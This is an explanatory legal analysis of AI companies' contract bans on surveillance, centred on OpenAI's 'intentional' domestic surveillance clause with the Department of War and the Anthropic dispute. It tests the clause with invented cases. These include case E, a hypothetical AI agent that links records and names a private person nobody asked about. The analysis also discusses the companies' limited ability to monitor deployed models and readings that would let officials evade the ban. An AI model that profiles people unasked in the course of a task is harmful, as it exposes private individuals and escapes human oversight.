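# Bans on intentional surveillance and AI analysis of lawfully collected data

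## What do AI companies' bans on surveillance say?

US defence and intelligence agencies have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, since at least 2024. The companies that build these models sell access under usage rules, which are contract terms that prohibit certain uses. Some companies have tried to rule out surveillance of Americans. Under a 2 March 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the company's models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

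An intent-based ban forbids an activity only when the user means to do it. Agencies often get information about Americans by buying records from commercial sellers or by picking up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and the ban fits these cases less well than that of an official who sets out to spy on a neighbour. A language model can read all of this information together and draw conclusions nobody requested. The dispute over whether the ban covers such analysis starts with the ban's wording.

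### The OpenAI clause and its first draft

OpenAI's web post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions of the text. The 28 February version lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". For intelligence work, it requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 (the presidential order that governs much intelligence collection abroad) and the department's own directives. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

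That sentence concedes a lot, because monitoring under some constraint is not "unconstrained" and the closing phrase ties the ban to laws that already applied. The words "private information" caused the most trouble. Axios' *Scoop* reported that they would have left location, web browsing and financial records bought from commercial sellers "up for grabs". After a public backlash, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the deal. Altman told employees that the company had been wrong to rush the announcement. The parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

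The amendment added two sentences. The first, quoted above, opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names three of the same authorities. The second records the department's understanding that the limit prohibits "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal or identifiable information. This improves on the first draft because the ban now expressly covers purchased data. Because the sentence covers "use" as well as "procurement", it can also apply to an analyst who runs a model over a dataset that another office bought years earlier.

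But both sentences include a requirement of intent, "intentionally" in one and "deliberate" in the other. OpenAI leaves both words out of its summary, printed just above the clause, and promises that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", which is a wider promise than the department made.

OpenAI also reported an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use its services without a new agreement. The two published sentences do not contain this assurance. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, explained on the day of the amendment that the assurance's scope is also unclear. Title 50 of the US Code governs most work of the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency, while Title 10 governs military operations, and the Defense Intelligence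 Agency works under both. Some people in the department who analyse data about people could therefore still use a model that is kept out of Title 50 work.

### Some terms

In surveillance statutes, a *U.S. person* is mainly a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The word "nationals" adds a small group, such as people born in American Samoa. A foreign student on a visa in Ohio is usually neither a U.S. person nor a national, so the clause does not protect them, even though surveilling them would be domestic in the ordinary sense.

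*Data brokers* are companies that compile records about people and sell them. Their stock includes the location trails that phone apps record. Anyone can buy such data, a government agency included, and the usual name for it is commercially available information. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on the consequence: agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. (The legal argument over whether they should be able to is a long one.)

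*Incidental collection* happens when an agency lawfully gathers a person's communications because that person was in touch with someone the agency had targeted. For example, if an agency targets an engineer in Karachi whose cousin in Ohio writes to him every week, it also gets the cousin's messages without having targeted the cousin. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, had incidental collection in mind when he wrote that OpenAI's agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". He pointed to Executive Order 12333, which Nolan describes as permitting collection abroad that can include Americans' data.

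*Aggregation* means combining records so that together they show more than each does alone. One parking receipt shows little, but a year of them, matched with phone locations and card payments, can show where someone worships and whom they see. Amodei says AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at scale.

It is unclear whether "surveillance" covers aggregation, which happens after collection. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column in the legal publication Lawfare, asked Anthropic whether it objects only to acquiring data about Americans or also to analysing data that somebody has already acquired. Wittes would limit the word to acquisition. He argues that a ban on analysis could cover vaccination records, or a dataset of where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing, which planners would want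 in order to spare them. Under his definition, a model that reads through a lawfully purchased file is not surveilling anyone, whatever it finds, so an intent-based ban would not apply. The reach of such a ban therefore depends heavily on how "surveillance" is defined, and OpenAI's published text does not define it.

### How the dispute arose

In July 2025 the department signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was already a supplier. Its usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

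In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Amodei's emails to Michael gave reasons about the technology as well as about principle. One is relevant to the word "intentionally", because Anthropic believed that using Claude for domestic mass surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If so, no rule based on the user's intent would cover all of the harm.

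On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract through which the department buys AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in public on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, adding that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI struck its deal the same day. Negotiations with Anthropic had not quite ended. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

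Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and had no basis under the procurement statute it invoked for treating the company as a saboteur. She vacated that designation and barred agencies from carrying out the president's order. The government had already appealed her March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and that appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

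On 25 September a panel of the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the second designation, made under a 2018 supply chain security law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it thought essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the petition was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,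 thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling settles what a ban on surveillance means or when a customer breaks it. Judge Lin took it as undisputed that the department may choose its own vendor. The dispute was over punishing a vendor for insisting on such a ban.

### What four companies agreed

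The department reached follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified networks. In May 2026 it made deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use", a phrase that on its face sets no limits beyond the law.

Most of the contract paperwork is not public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the four prototype contracts and later amendments, but only OpenAI's set includes a contract for classified networks. The government blacked out that contract's entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI's set also included two documents in which the department asked the company to keep refusals to a minimum. Both the department and OpenAI say these were drafts released by mistake.

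| Company | Known terms on surveillance | Company's hold over the model in use | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans; refused "all lawful uses" without it | Cannot see prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model | Redacted prototype contract; court findings on the policy and the negotiations |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with bans on "intentional" domestic surveillance and "deliberate" tracking through bought data | Cloud-only access, its own technical controls, cleared staff | Clauses that OpenAI chose to publish; redacted contract papers |
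| Google | Classified-network contract not yet released | No oversight section in the released papers | Redacted prototype contract and amendments |
| xAI | Classified-network contract not yet released | No oversight section in the released papers | Redacted prototype contract and amendments |

Only OpenAI's published wording depends on intent. Anthropic's ban, as the court describes it, doesn't mention intent but relies on the term "mass surveillance". Wittes points out that this is not a term of art in American law and covers both lawful activity, such as filming road traffic from an aircraft, and plainly unlawful activity, such as bulk targeting of Americans' communications without warrants. A customer could therefore keep to the letter of Anthropic's ban by arguing that its surveillance was not "mass", while under OpenAI's it could argue that the surveillance was not intentional.

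Outsiders can check little about these contracts. The public knows OpenAI's clauses because the company posted them, and Anthropic's position because it sued. The best guide to Google's and xAI's classified contracts is Hegseth's January instruction, which would put "any lawful use" in both.

### The argument against the ban

Critics have attacked these terms from several directions. Put together, their points make a single argument with four premises:

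1. The ban reaches only surveillance that the user intends.
2. By aggregating data that it already holds, an agency can learn what surveillance would have taught it, without anyone having an intent to surveil that an outsider could prove.
3. Background law does not forbid this, so a contract for "all lawful purposes" lets it through.
4. The AI company cannot enforce the ban.

If all four hold, an intent-based ban does not constrain a model that draws conclusions from bought or incidentally collected data.

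In an invented case, a naval intelligence office buys a month of phone location records for the streets around a base, suspecting that foreign agents are photographing ships. An analyst asks an AI model which phones show unusual movements. The model picks out eleven, works out where each one spends the night, and reports that one belongs to a local woman who visits a union office on Tuesdays and a clinic on Fridays. The analyst could truthfully say the search was for spies, but the office now knows roughly what it would have learned by having the woman followed.

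The first two premises create the gap in this story, and the other two rule out ways to avoid it. Premise 1 rests on the text and depends on a narrow reading of "intentionally". If the word also covers results that the user knows will follow, the office may be in breach once it learns what the model does with such records and carries on. Premise 2 is a claim about what the technology can do. Amodei makes it, and so does Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who told Nolan that an agency which buys data in bulk and lets AI analyse it "may end up, in effect, engaging in mass surveillance of Americans". Both have a stake in the argument, so their word alone does not establish the premise.

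On premise 3, Jain said categorically that the law neither restricts nor prohibits that practice. Amodei has written that to the extent AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up". If the law does forbid what the naval office did, it provides the protection missing from the contract, and the word "intentionally" does little harm.

Premise 4 has firm support in one case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for the department is purely contractual, that the company cannot enforce it by technical means, and that it cannot directly see how the department uses Claude. The version of Claude built for national security users scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot access the scores. The D.C. Circuit's remark about built-in restrictions does not contradict this. Training can make a model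 refuse certain requests wherever it runs, but the company still will not learn that a user rephrased a request and got an answer. In the naval case, the analyst would not need to rephrase the question, because it looks harmless.

OpenAI is in a different position because it runs the model on cloud servers and keeps what it calls full discretion over its safety stack, the technical controls around the model, such as classifiers that flag forbidden uses. It could, at least in principle, block the eleven-phone analysis because of what the output contains, without having to prove anyone's intent. Premise 4 therefore has to be argued separately for each company. For OpenAI, it depends on what the controls can detect and what the redacted oversight section allows.

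### The Pentagon's and OpenAI's answer

The department rejects the argument at the third premise. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". An unnamed official told Axios that the department's readiness to add the March language showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, argues that the department already has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum, and blames the breakdown on personalities and politics. Whatever one thinks of the clause, the department has a reasonable democratic argument that elected officials and the laws they answer to, rather than a vendor,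 should set the limits on the military. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view of who must balance the risks.

OpenAI says it relies on several safeguards together: the contract excludes domestic surveillance, existing law heavily restricts it, and the company's controls and cleared engineers would catch any that the contract and the law failed to prevent. Asked whether the deal would allow mass surveillance of U.S. persons, OpenAI replied that it was "confident that this cannot happen". OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

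Both answers are weak because they depend on the word "illegal". Some of what people call mass surveillance is a crime, but on Jain's account it is lawful to buy location records and analyze them with a model. If the department does not count that analysis as surveillance, it can do it while honestly denying any interest in illegal mass surveillance. OpenAI's layers also depend on what is illegal, since the contract defines permitted use by reference to law and opens its ban with "Consistent with applicable laws". Two of the three safeguards therefore work only to the extent that the third premise is false.

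OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the surveillance laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. Jain, who had only the first version of the text, found nothing in it to stop the policies from changing. In the published wording, the sentence on autonomous weapons cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on intelligence work refers only to undated "applicable DoD directives", which the department writes itself.

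## When does surveillance count as intentional?

The critics' first premise is that the ban reaches only surveillance the user intends. Criminal lawyers have a settled vocabulary for examining a claim like that. American lawyers usually start from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal codes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. It grades the states of mind in which a person can bring about a forbidden result:

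- A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is their "conscious object".
- A person acts *knowingly* when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it.
- A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- A person acts *negligently* when they should be aware of such a risk and are not.

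Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Recklessness is enough for a crime whose definition mentions no state of mind, so a legislature that writes "intentionally" requires prosecutors to prove more than if it had left the word out.

The most important distinction here is between purpose and knowledge, which philosophers describe as the difference between what a person aims at and what they merely foresee. Jeremy Bentham called a foreseen but unwanted result "obliquely" intentional. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a child rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She is practically certain that the blast will kill the night guard, whom she would prefer not to hurt. She kills him knowingly but not purposely, since her plan would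 have worked just as well if he had called in sick. But people also intend the means they choose, so if she had needed to kill the guard to reach the building, she would have intended his death, even if she regretted it.

Lawyers disagree about which side of this gap "intentionally" falls on. In the Code it means purposely. Federal wiretap law is equally strict. The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Intentional" State Of Mind*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, quotes the Senate report on a 1986 amendment as requiring that the conduct or result be the person's "conscious objective". Congress wanted to make clear that inadvertent interception is not a crime.

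Other drafters have defined intent more broadly. Under a model criminal code from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a person acts intentionally if they act either purposely or knowingly. The American Law Institute itself took the wider view in its *Restatement of Torts*, under which a person intends a result if they believe it is substantially certain to follow. The newsletter thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reprinted a law firm chief executive's informal opinion that courts use "intentionally" to mean something between "purposely" and "knowingly". The chief executive was surprised that the ban did not extend at least to recklessness.

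None of these definitions binds a judge interpreting a contract. Breach of contract doesn't normally depend on a party's state of mind, so a supplier that delivers late is in breach however hard it tried. The word "intentionally" therefore adds a fault requirement that an ordinary contract term would not have. The parties may have defined the word, but the public hasn't seen a definition. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had supplied the full final contract by September.

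Government lawyers have read intent very narrowly before. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that an interrogator who knows his methods will cause severe pain lacks the "specific intent" that the torture statute requires unless causing that pain is his objective. The department later withdrew the memorandum, and "specific intent" is a stricter phrase than "intentionally", but the advice shows how much executive branch lawyers can excuse by distinguishing what someone knows will happen from what he is trying to do.

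### Five cases

Five invented cases help in working out what the clause covers.

- Case A: an analyst asks a model for a full profile of a named American, drawn from purchased records.
- Case B: an analyst asks who attended a political rally in Ohio and later travelled to Washington.
- Case C: an analyst asks for a summary of a foreign target's messages, and the summary also profiles the Americans who wrote to the target.
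- Case D: to protect a military base, a model sorts the phone trails recorded nearby into groups. The trails have no names attached, and most belong to Americans.
- Case E: an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by itself, is tidying a supplier database when it links some records and names a private person. Nobody asked it to.

The naval office's search for spies near its base began as case D. It moved towards case E when the model inferred where the local woman slept and which clinic she visited.

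### Whose intent, and at what moment?

The phrase "intentionally used" does not specify whose intent counts. The obvious candidate is the analyst who writes the prompt. In cases A and B, the analyst wants information about particular people or about everyone who fits a description, and the prompt shows this.

The agency's own intent might also count, because the Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, and a court could treat a government office the same way. Suppose four analysts each run one harmless-looking search on the same neighbourhood, and a fifth merges the results. Perhaps none of them meant to profile anybody. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees separately knew. This works better for knowledge than for purpose, because adding up five people's aims does not produce an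 aim that none of them had.

The model itself is unlikely to count as the party with intent, even though an agent may write out a plan that includes identifying someone. The Code lists human beings, corporations and unincorporated associations as persons, but not software. In case E, a court that borrowed the Code's definitions would therefore find no intent unless it could trace the naming back to a human decision.

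Whether surveillance counts as intentional depends as much on when intent is judged as on who is targeted. When an agency collects the messages of an engineer in Karachi, it isn't targeting the cousin in Ohio who writes to him. If an analyst later searches the stored messages for the cousin's name, that search clearly targets the cousin. But if the analyst asks only about the engineer and the model's answer includes a paragraph on the cousin's debts and politics, the harm occurs when the model makes those inferences, and nobody intended it.

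Surveillance statutes mostly apply their intent requirements to collection. Section 702, for instance, limits whom an agency may "intentionally target". Wiretap law has a separate, more lenient rule for later use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice page, using an intercepted call violates that rule only if the user knows, or has reason to know, that the interception was illegal. If the interception was lawful, the rule does not prohibit even deliberate use of the call.

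The OpenAI clause is better drafted than these statutes on this point. It regulates use of the AI system, so the natural time to judge intent is when somebody runs the model. An office that bought location data to look for foreign spies could not cite that purpose to excuse an analyst's later query about an American.

Whichever moment counts, a court would usually have to infer intent from conduct. In *In re Pharmatrak, Inc. Privacy Litig.* (2003), a company's software collected names and medical details from some visitors to drug makers' websites, although the company had assured the drug makers that it would not. The federal appeals court held that inadvertent interception does not meet the wiretap statute's intent requirement, and the trial judge later ruled for the company on that ground. But another court drew from the same decision the principle that it is more reasonable to infer intent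 when the conduct serves the party's own interest. If an agency files and uses profiles that a model produced without being asked, it would find it harder to argue that the next such profile was inadvertent.

### The clause, word by word

"Intentionally" and "deliberate" have drawn more criticism than any other words in the March amendment. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, thinks the parties could argue over whether the ban covers only purposeful monitoring or also information about particular people that a broader task happens to produce. Compliance would then depend on how the department describes a task rather than on what the task does, and the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI calls the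 qualifier "the get out of jail free card". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to both words because the government has insisted for years that it surveils Americans only incidentally.

As The Intercept points out, "incidental" here means secondary rather than accidental. The agency knows that it will collect Americans' data, but that is not its purpose. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives an example from data purchases. U.S. Special Operations Command bought bulk location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were American, the command held sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

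A U.S. official has relied on a word like "intentional" before. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Within months, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

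Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, gives the broad reading in a personal post, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He argues that people were paying too much attention to the "legalese" and that a contract matters as a shared understanding. He takes the understanding here to rule out domestic mass surveillance, even when it consists only of running the models over data that anyone could buy. A shared understanding does count in contract law if both parties share it. But the only understanding the department has publicly endorsed includes the word "deliberate", which is missing from Barak's version.

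A purpose requirement is also less lenient than many of the critics assume. Under the Code, it applies to a person's conduct and its results, while awareness is enough for the surrounding circumstances. Someone who deliberately follows a phone around Columbus, aware that its owner is American, therefore meets the purpose requirement of a rule against tracking Americans, even if they don't care about the owner's nationality. Avoiding finding out doesn't help, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. An analyst who honestly believes that building a profile isn't "surveillance" would have no defense on that ground either, since the Code does not excuse mistakes about what a rule means.

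The department could reply that "of U.S. persons" means the user must be aiming at U.S. persons, as in the rules on targeting. On that view, mapping all the phones in a city to look for foreigners is not deliberate tracking of Americans. The published text fits both readings.

The department could also avoid the ban, whatever its intent, by relying on a narrow definition of "surveillance." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, made this argument in the role of an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, in comments that thezvi reprinted. (Carson co-founded Public First, a political committee that backs AI safety regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic.) The clause cites FISA, which Carson paraphrases as defining surveillance as using a device to acquire the contents of a wire communication to or from someone in the United States. The full definition has four branches, all about acquiring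 communications or other information. If the contract uses that definition, running a model over purchased location data isn't surveillance. Laperruque reports that the government has made a similar argument for over a decade, claiming that searching its own database for an American's messages isn't surveillance because the surveillance ended at collection.

Officials have used "collection" in an equally specialised way. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten whose writers are not lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law, says the government calls amassing data "gathering" and reserves "collecting" for searching it later. Clapper's answer makes some sense on that usage. An agency that used both specialised definitions could deny surveillance at every stage. It could say that it collects nothing until somebody searches the data, and that the search does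 not count because surveillance ended with collection.

The contract's wording is good evidence against the reading of Carson's imagined lawyer. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but the contract uses "surveillance" alone. More importantly, the amendment's second sentence, which opens "For the avoidance of doubt", covers the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired information. Buying and reading a file involves no interception, so those words would have no effect if "surveillance" had only FISA's meaning, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. Wittes's proposal to limit the word to acquisition has the same problem. His argument is stronger against Anthropic's wording, which, as far as the public knows, doesn't mention bought data.

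Carson admitted that "tracking" and "monitoring" would give his evil lawyer more trouble because, as far as he recalled, they are not terms of art. The lawyer would say that both words imply persistence, and that tracking also requires someone whom the analyst is following. A question like "Who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone around 41st Street on March 2nd?" involves neither. Case B is a question of this kind, and the lawyer thinks it falls outside the agreement altogether.

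Ordinary usage suggests that an analyst who reconstructs someone's route from a month of location records has tracked them, even if the query took two seconds, because the records already cover a sustained period. Laperruque thinks the term could cover some kinds of analysis but not others, so that working out where a person has been would be tracking but giving them a social score would not. He lists military uses that would test this distinction: following movements through stretches of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas", profiling people who visited certain websites, or running threat assessments when troops deploy to American cities.

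"Personal or identifiable information" has had less attention, though it matters a lot in case D. A narrow reading covers records with a name, number or address, but not a trail labelled only with a random code. A broad reading covers anything an analyst could connect to a person with some effort. Federal practice favours the broad reading. The standard government term is "personally identifiable information", and the White House budget office's definition includes data that identifies someone only when combined with other data. But the contract uses a slightly different phrase, and nothing published shows whether the parties meant the same thing. Barak lists mass de-anonymisation of data among the dangers he wants AI companies to track, so he would probably reject the narrow reading.

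Tillipman observes that "Consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the ban or put a condition on it. She leans towards the condition, because the rest of the published language also defines its limits by reference to law that the department interprets first. EFF objects that the government's reading of those laws has allowed mass surveillance in the past. If the phrase instead reinforces the ban, the department has to comply with both the ban and existing law. One argument for this reading is that a ban on only what is already illegal would add nothing to a contract that permits only "lawful purposes". The parties are unlikely to have reopened a signed deal to add such a sentence, unless the point was public relations, as some critics suspect.

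The other phrase is "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", where a drafter would normally write "this limitation prohibits". Carson's evil lawyer would argue that the wording must be weaker because it is different. The law firm's chief executive thought it might help a court decide what the parties had agreed but would do little else. thezvi is more hopeful because the department has put its reading in writing, which makes it potentially enforceable and gives OpenAI a basis for technical controls.

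### Who counts as a U.S. person?

FISA's definition of a U.S. person also includes American corporations, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. A union or a church can therefore be a U.S. person, which matters in case B if the analyst is interested in the group that organised the rally.

Workers on temporary visas, undocumented immigrants and most foreign students fall outside the definition. The Fourth Amendment covers more people. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court described "the people" it protects as those who belong to the national community or have developed sufficient connection with it. The clause cites the Amendment but uses the narrower statutory term. An engineer in Texas on a work visa may well have constitutional protection from unreasonable searches but has none from the ban.

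The word "domestic" may further narrow who is protected. An American citizen in Berlin is a U.S. person, but the department could argue that watching her there is not domestic surveillance. The "avoidance of doubt" sentence omits the word, so it may protect her, unless a court holds that a clarifying sentence cannot broaden the ban.

The ban is harder to apply to raw data, because phone data doesn't show its owner's citizenship. Under the department's intelligence rules, analysts presume that a person abroad is not a U.S. person until specific information shows otherwise. For nameless records from overseas, the protection would therefore begin only after someone had identified the people in them, which the ban is supposed to prevent.

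The clause does not protect people with no American connection. Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* (2026) criticises the whole dispute for this, since the capacity that AI firms sell to militaries can be used on anyone's data. Barak concedes the gap but says the exclusion of the department's intelligence agencies "somewhat mitigates" his worry about it. He also says it is worse for a government to spy on its own people because of the power it holds over them.

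### Lawyers who welcomed the amendment

Some of the same lawyers think the March text is better, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it a significant improvement on the earlier surveillance language. He found it understandable that a defence contractor could not publish its whole contract, and noted that Anthropic had not published one either. But he thought that without the full text, the public could only choose whether to trust OpenAI.

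Before considering how a lawyer might read the language in bad faith, Carson wrote that it seems an improvement "if executed in good faith". Current law lets intelligence agencies analyse Americans through commercial databases, so a contract that stops this goes further than the law does. He added that intelligence work mostly does depend on people acting in good faith, and that history shows they usually do. But he told The Intercept that week that he doubted the exclusion of the NSA was in the contract at all. Laperruque finds it encouraging that the sentence mentions use as well as procurement, because an agency can also cause harm through what it does with data after obtaining it.

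The amendment improves on both the February draft and existing law for an official who wants to comply, while Carson's hostile reading is about an official who wants a way around the amendment. Both judgements can be right, but a contract term also needs to work when an official is trying to avoid it, because that is when the parties would end up in court.

### Which cases does the clause cover?

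The table applies three of the Code's grades to the five cases, assuming in the clause's favour that analysing data already held can count as surveillance or tracking. The last column lists what a defender could still dispute under OpenAI's actual wording.

| Case | If the rule requires purpose | If knowledge is enough | If recklessness is enough | Remaining dispute over the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
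| A. Profile of a named American | Breach | Breach | Breach | Whether a one-off profile is "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring" |
| B. Who was at the rally and then travelled | Breach | Breach | Breach | Whether a single search for unnamed people is "tracking" |
| C. Summary that also profiles American correspondents | No breach | Breach once the analyst is practically certain that such summaries include profiles | Breach if the analyst ignores a serious known risk without justification | Whether reading lawfully collected messages is "surveillance" |
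| D. Grouping unnamed phone trails near a base | Disputed | Breach | Breach | Whether nameless trails are "identifiable" |
| E. Agent names a person unasked | No breach | No breach, unless earlier runs made it practically certain | Breach if the operator knew of a serious risk and ran it without justification | Whether anyone "used" the system for this |

Only case A clearly falls within the clause. The analyst names an American and wants the profile, and the records are commercially acquired, a kind the amendment mentions. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would call even this case surveillance, but its lawyers would have to explain why a sentence about using purchased personal information doesn't apply.

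Some of OpenAI's summaries of its policy are weaker on this point than the published clause. Its "red line" rules out *mass* domestic surveillance, and in September its spokesman, Nate Evans, described the signed agreement to The Intercept in the same terms. Profiling one person is not mass surveillance in any usual sense. The clause isn't limited to mass surveillance, so it gives the woman near the naval base more protection than the summaries do.

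Case B is open because it is unclear whether a single search over old records is tracking, which a one-line definition could settle. A stricter or looser standard of intent would make no difference, because the analyst wants to know who went to the rally and where they went afterwards, and knows that people at a rally in Ohio are mostly Americans.

Case D is disputed under both headings. The office will say that it aims to protect the base and that Americans' trails are a side effect, which is only partly convincing. To spot an unusual phone, the model has to learn what the usual ones do, and most of those belong to Americans. Their trails are part of the method, unlike the night guard in the factory, whose presence did nothing for the bomber's plan. So the office intends to process these trails, and it knows they belong to Americans. It is less clear whether the office intends to *track*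 these people as long as the output is a set of anonymous groups. But if it plans to follow up any phone that looks suspicious, it already has a purpose to track, since under the Code a conditional purpose is normally still a purpose.

An intent requirement would not cover cases C and E. In C, the analyst wanted to know about the foreigner. After reading twenty such summaries, each with a paragraph on an American cousin, the analyst can expect the twenty-first to have one too, so a rule that counted knowledge would apply, but a rule that required intent in the Code's sense still would not. In E, even a knowledge rule would not apply on the first occasion, because nobody could have been practically certain that an agent sorting supplier records would name a private citizen. A recklessness rule might cover an operator who had seen warnings and gave the agent the data anyway, but the Code requires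 that the risk be "unjustifiable", and a military office will usually have a justification to offer. A negligence rule would cover an operator who should have known of the risk.

A knowledge standard also gives an office a motive not to review its agents' logs, because once it learns that they profile Americans, it acts knowingly. The Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but this limits the problem only where somebody already suspects the profiling.

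## Did limits on intent keep Americans out of foreign surveillance?

No court has interpreted the OpenAI clause, but American intelligence agencies have worked under a law with a similar limit since 2008. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, without a warrant for each person, as long as they did not "intentionally" target people in the United States. In 2011 a judge had to decide what that word meant when an agency knew it was collecting Americans' private messages. His problem resembled case C, in which an analyst learns from experience that summaries of a foreigner's messages also profile Americans.

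Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but collection continues under an earlier court authorisation, so the agencies still follow its procedures.

### How the collection works

Most of the public detail about the current procedures comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board, known as PCLOB, is a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. Collection goes through four steps:

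1. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) what kinds of intelligence they want. The four current categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The court reviews the agencies' procedures but does not approve individual targets.
2. An analyst chooses a foreigner abroad who is likely to have information in one of those categories, and "tasks" a selector, such as the person's email address or phone number.
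3. The government orders companies to help. Internet service providers hand over messages to and from the selector. In "upstream" collection, the NSA's own devices scan traffic on the internet's backbone, the main lines that connect networks.
4. Under *minimization* rules, agencies limit how long they keep information about Americans and whom they give it to. A report normally replaces an American's name with a generic term, unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence.

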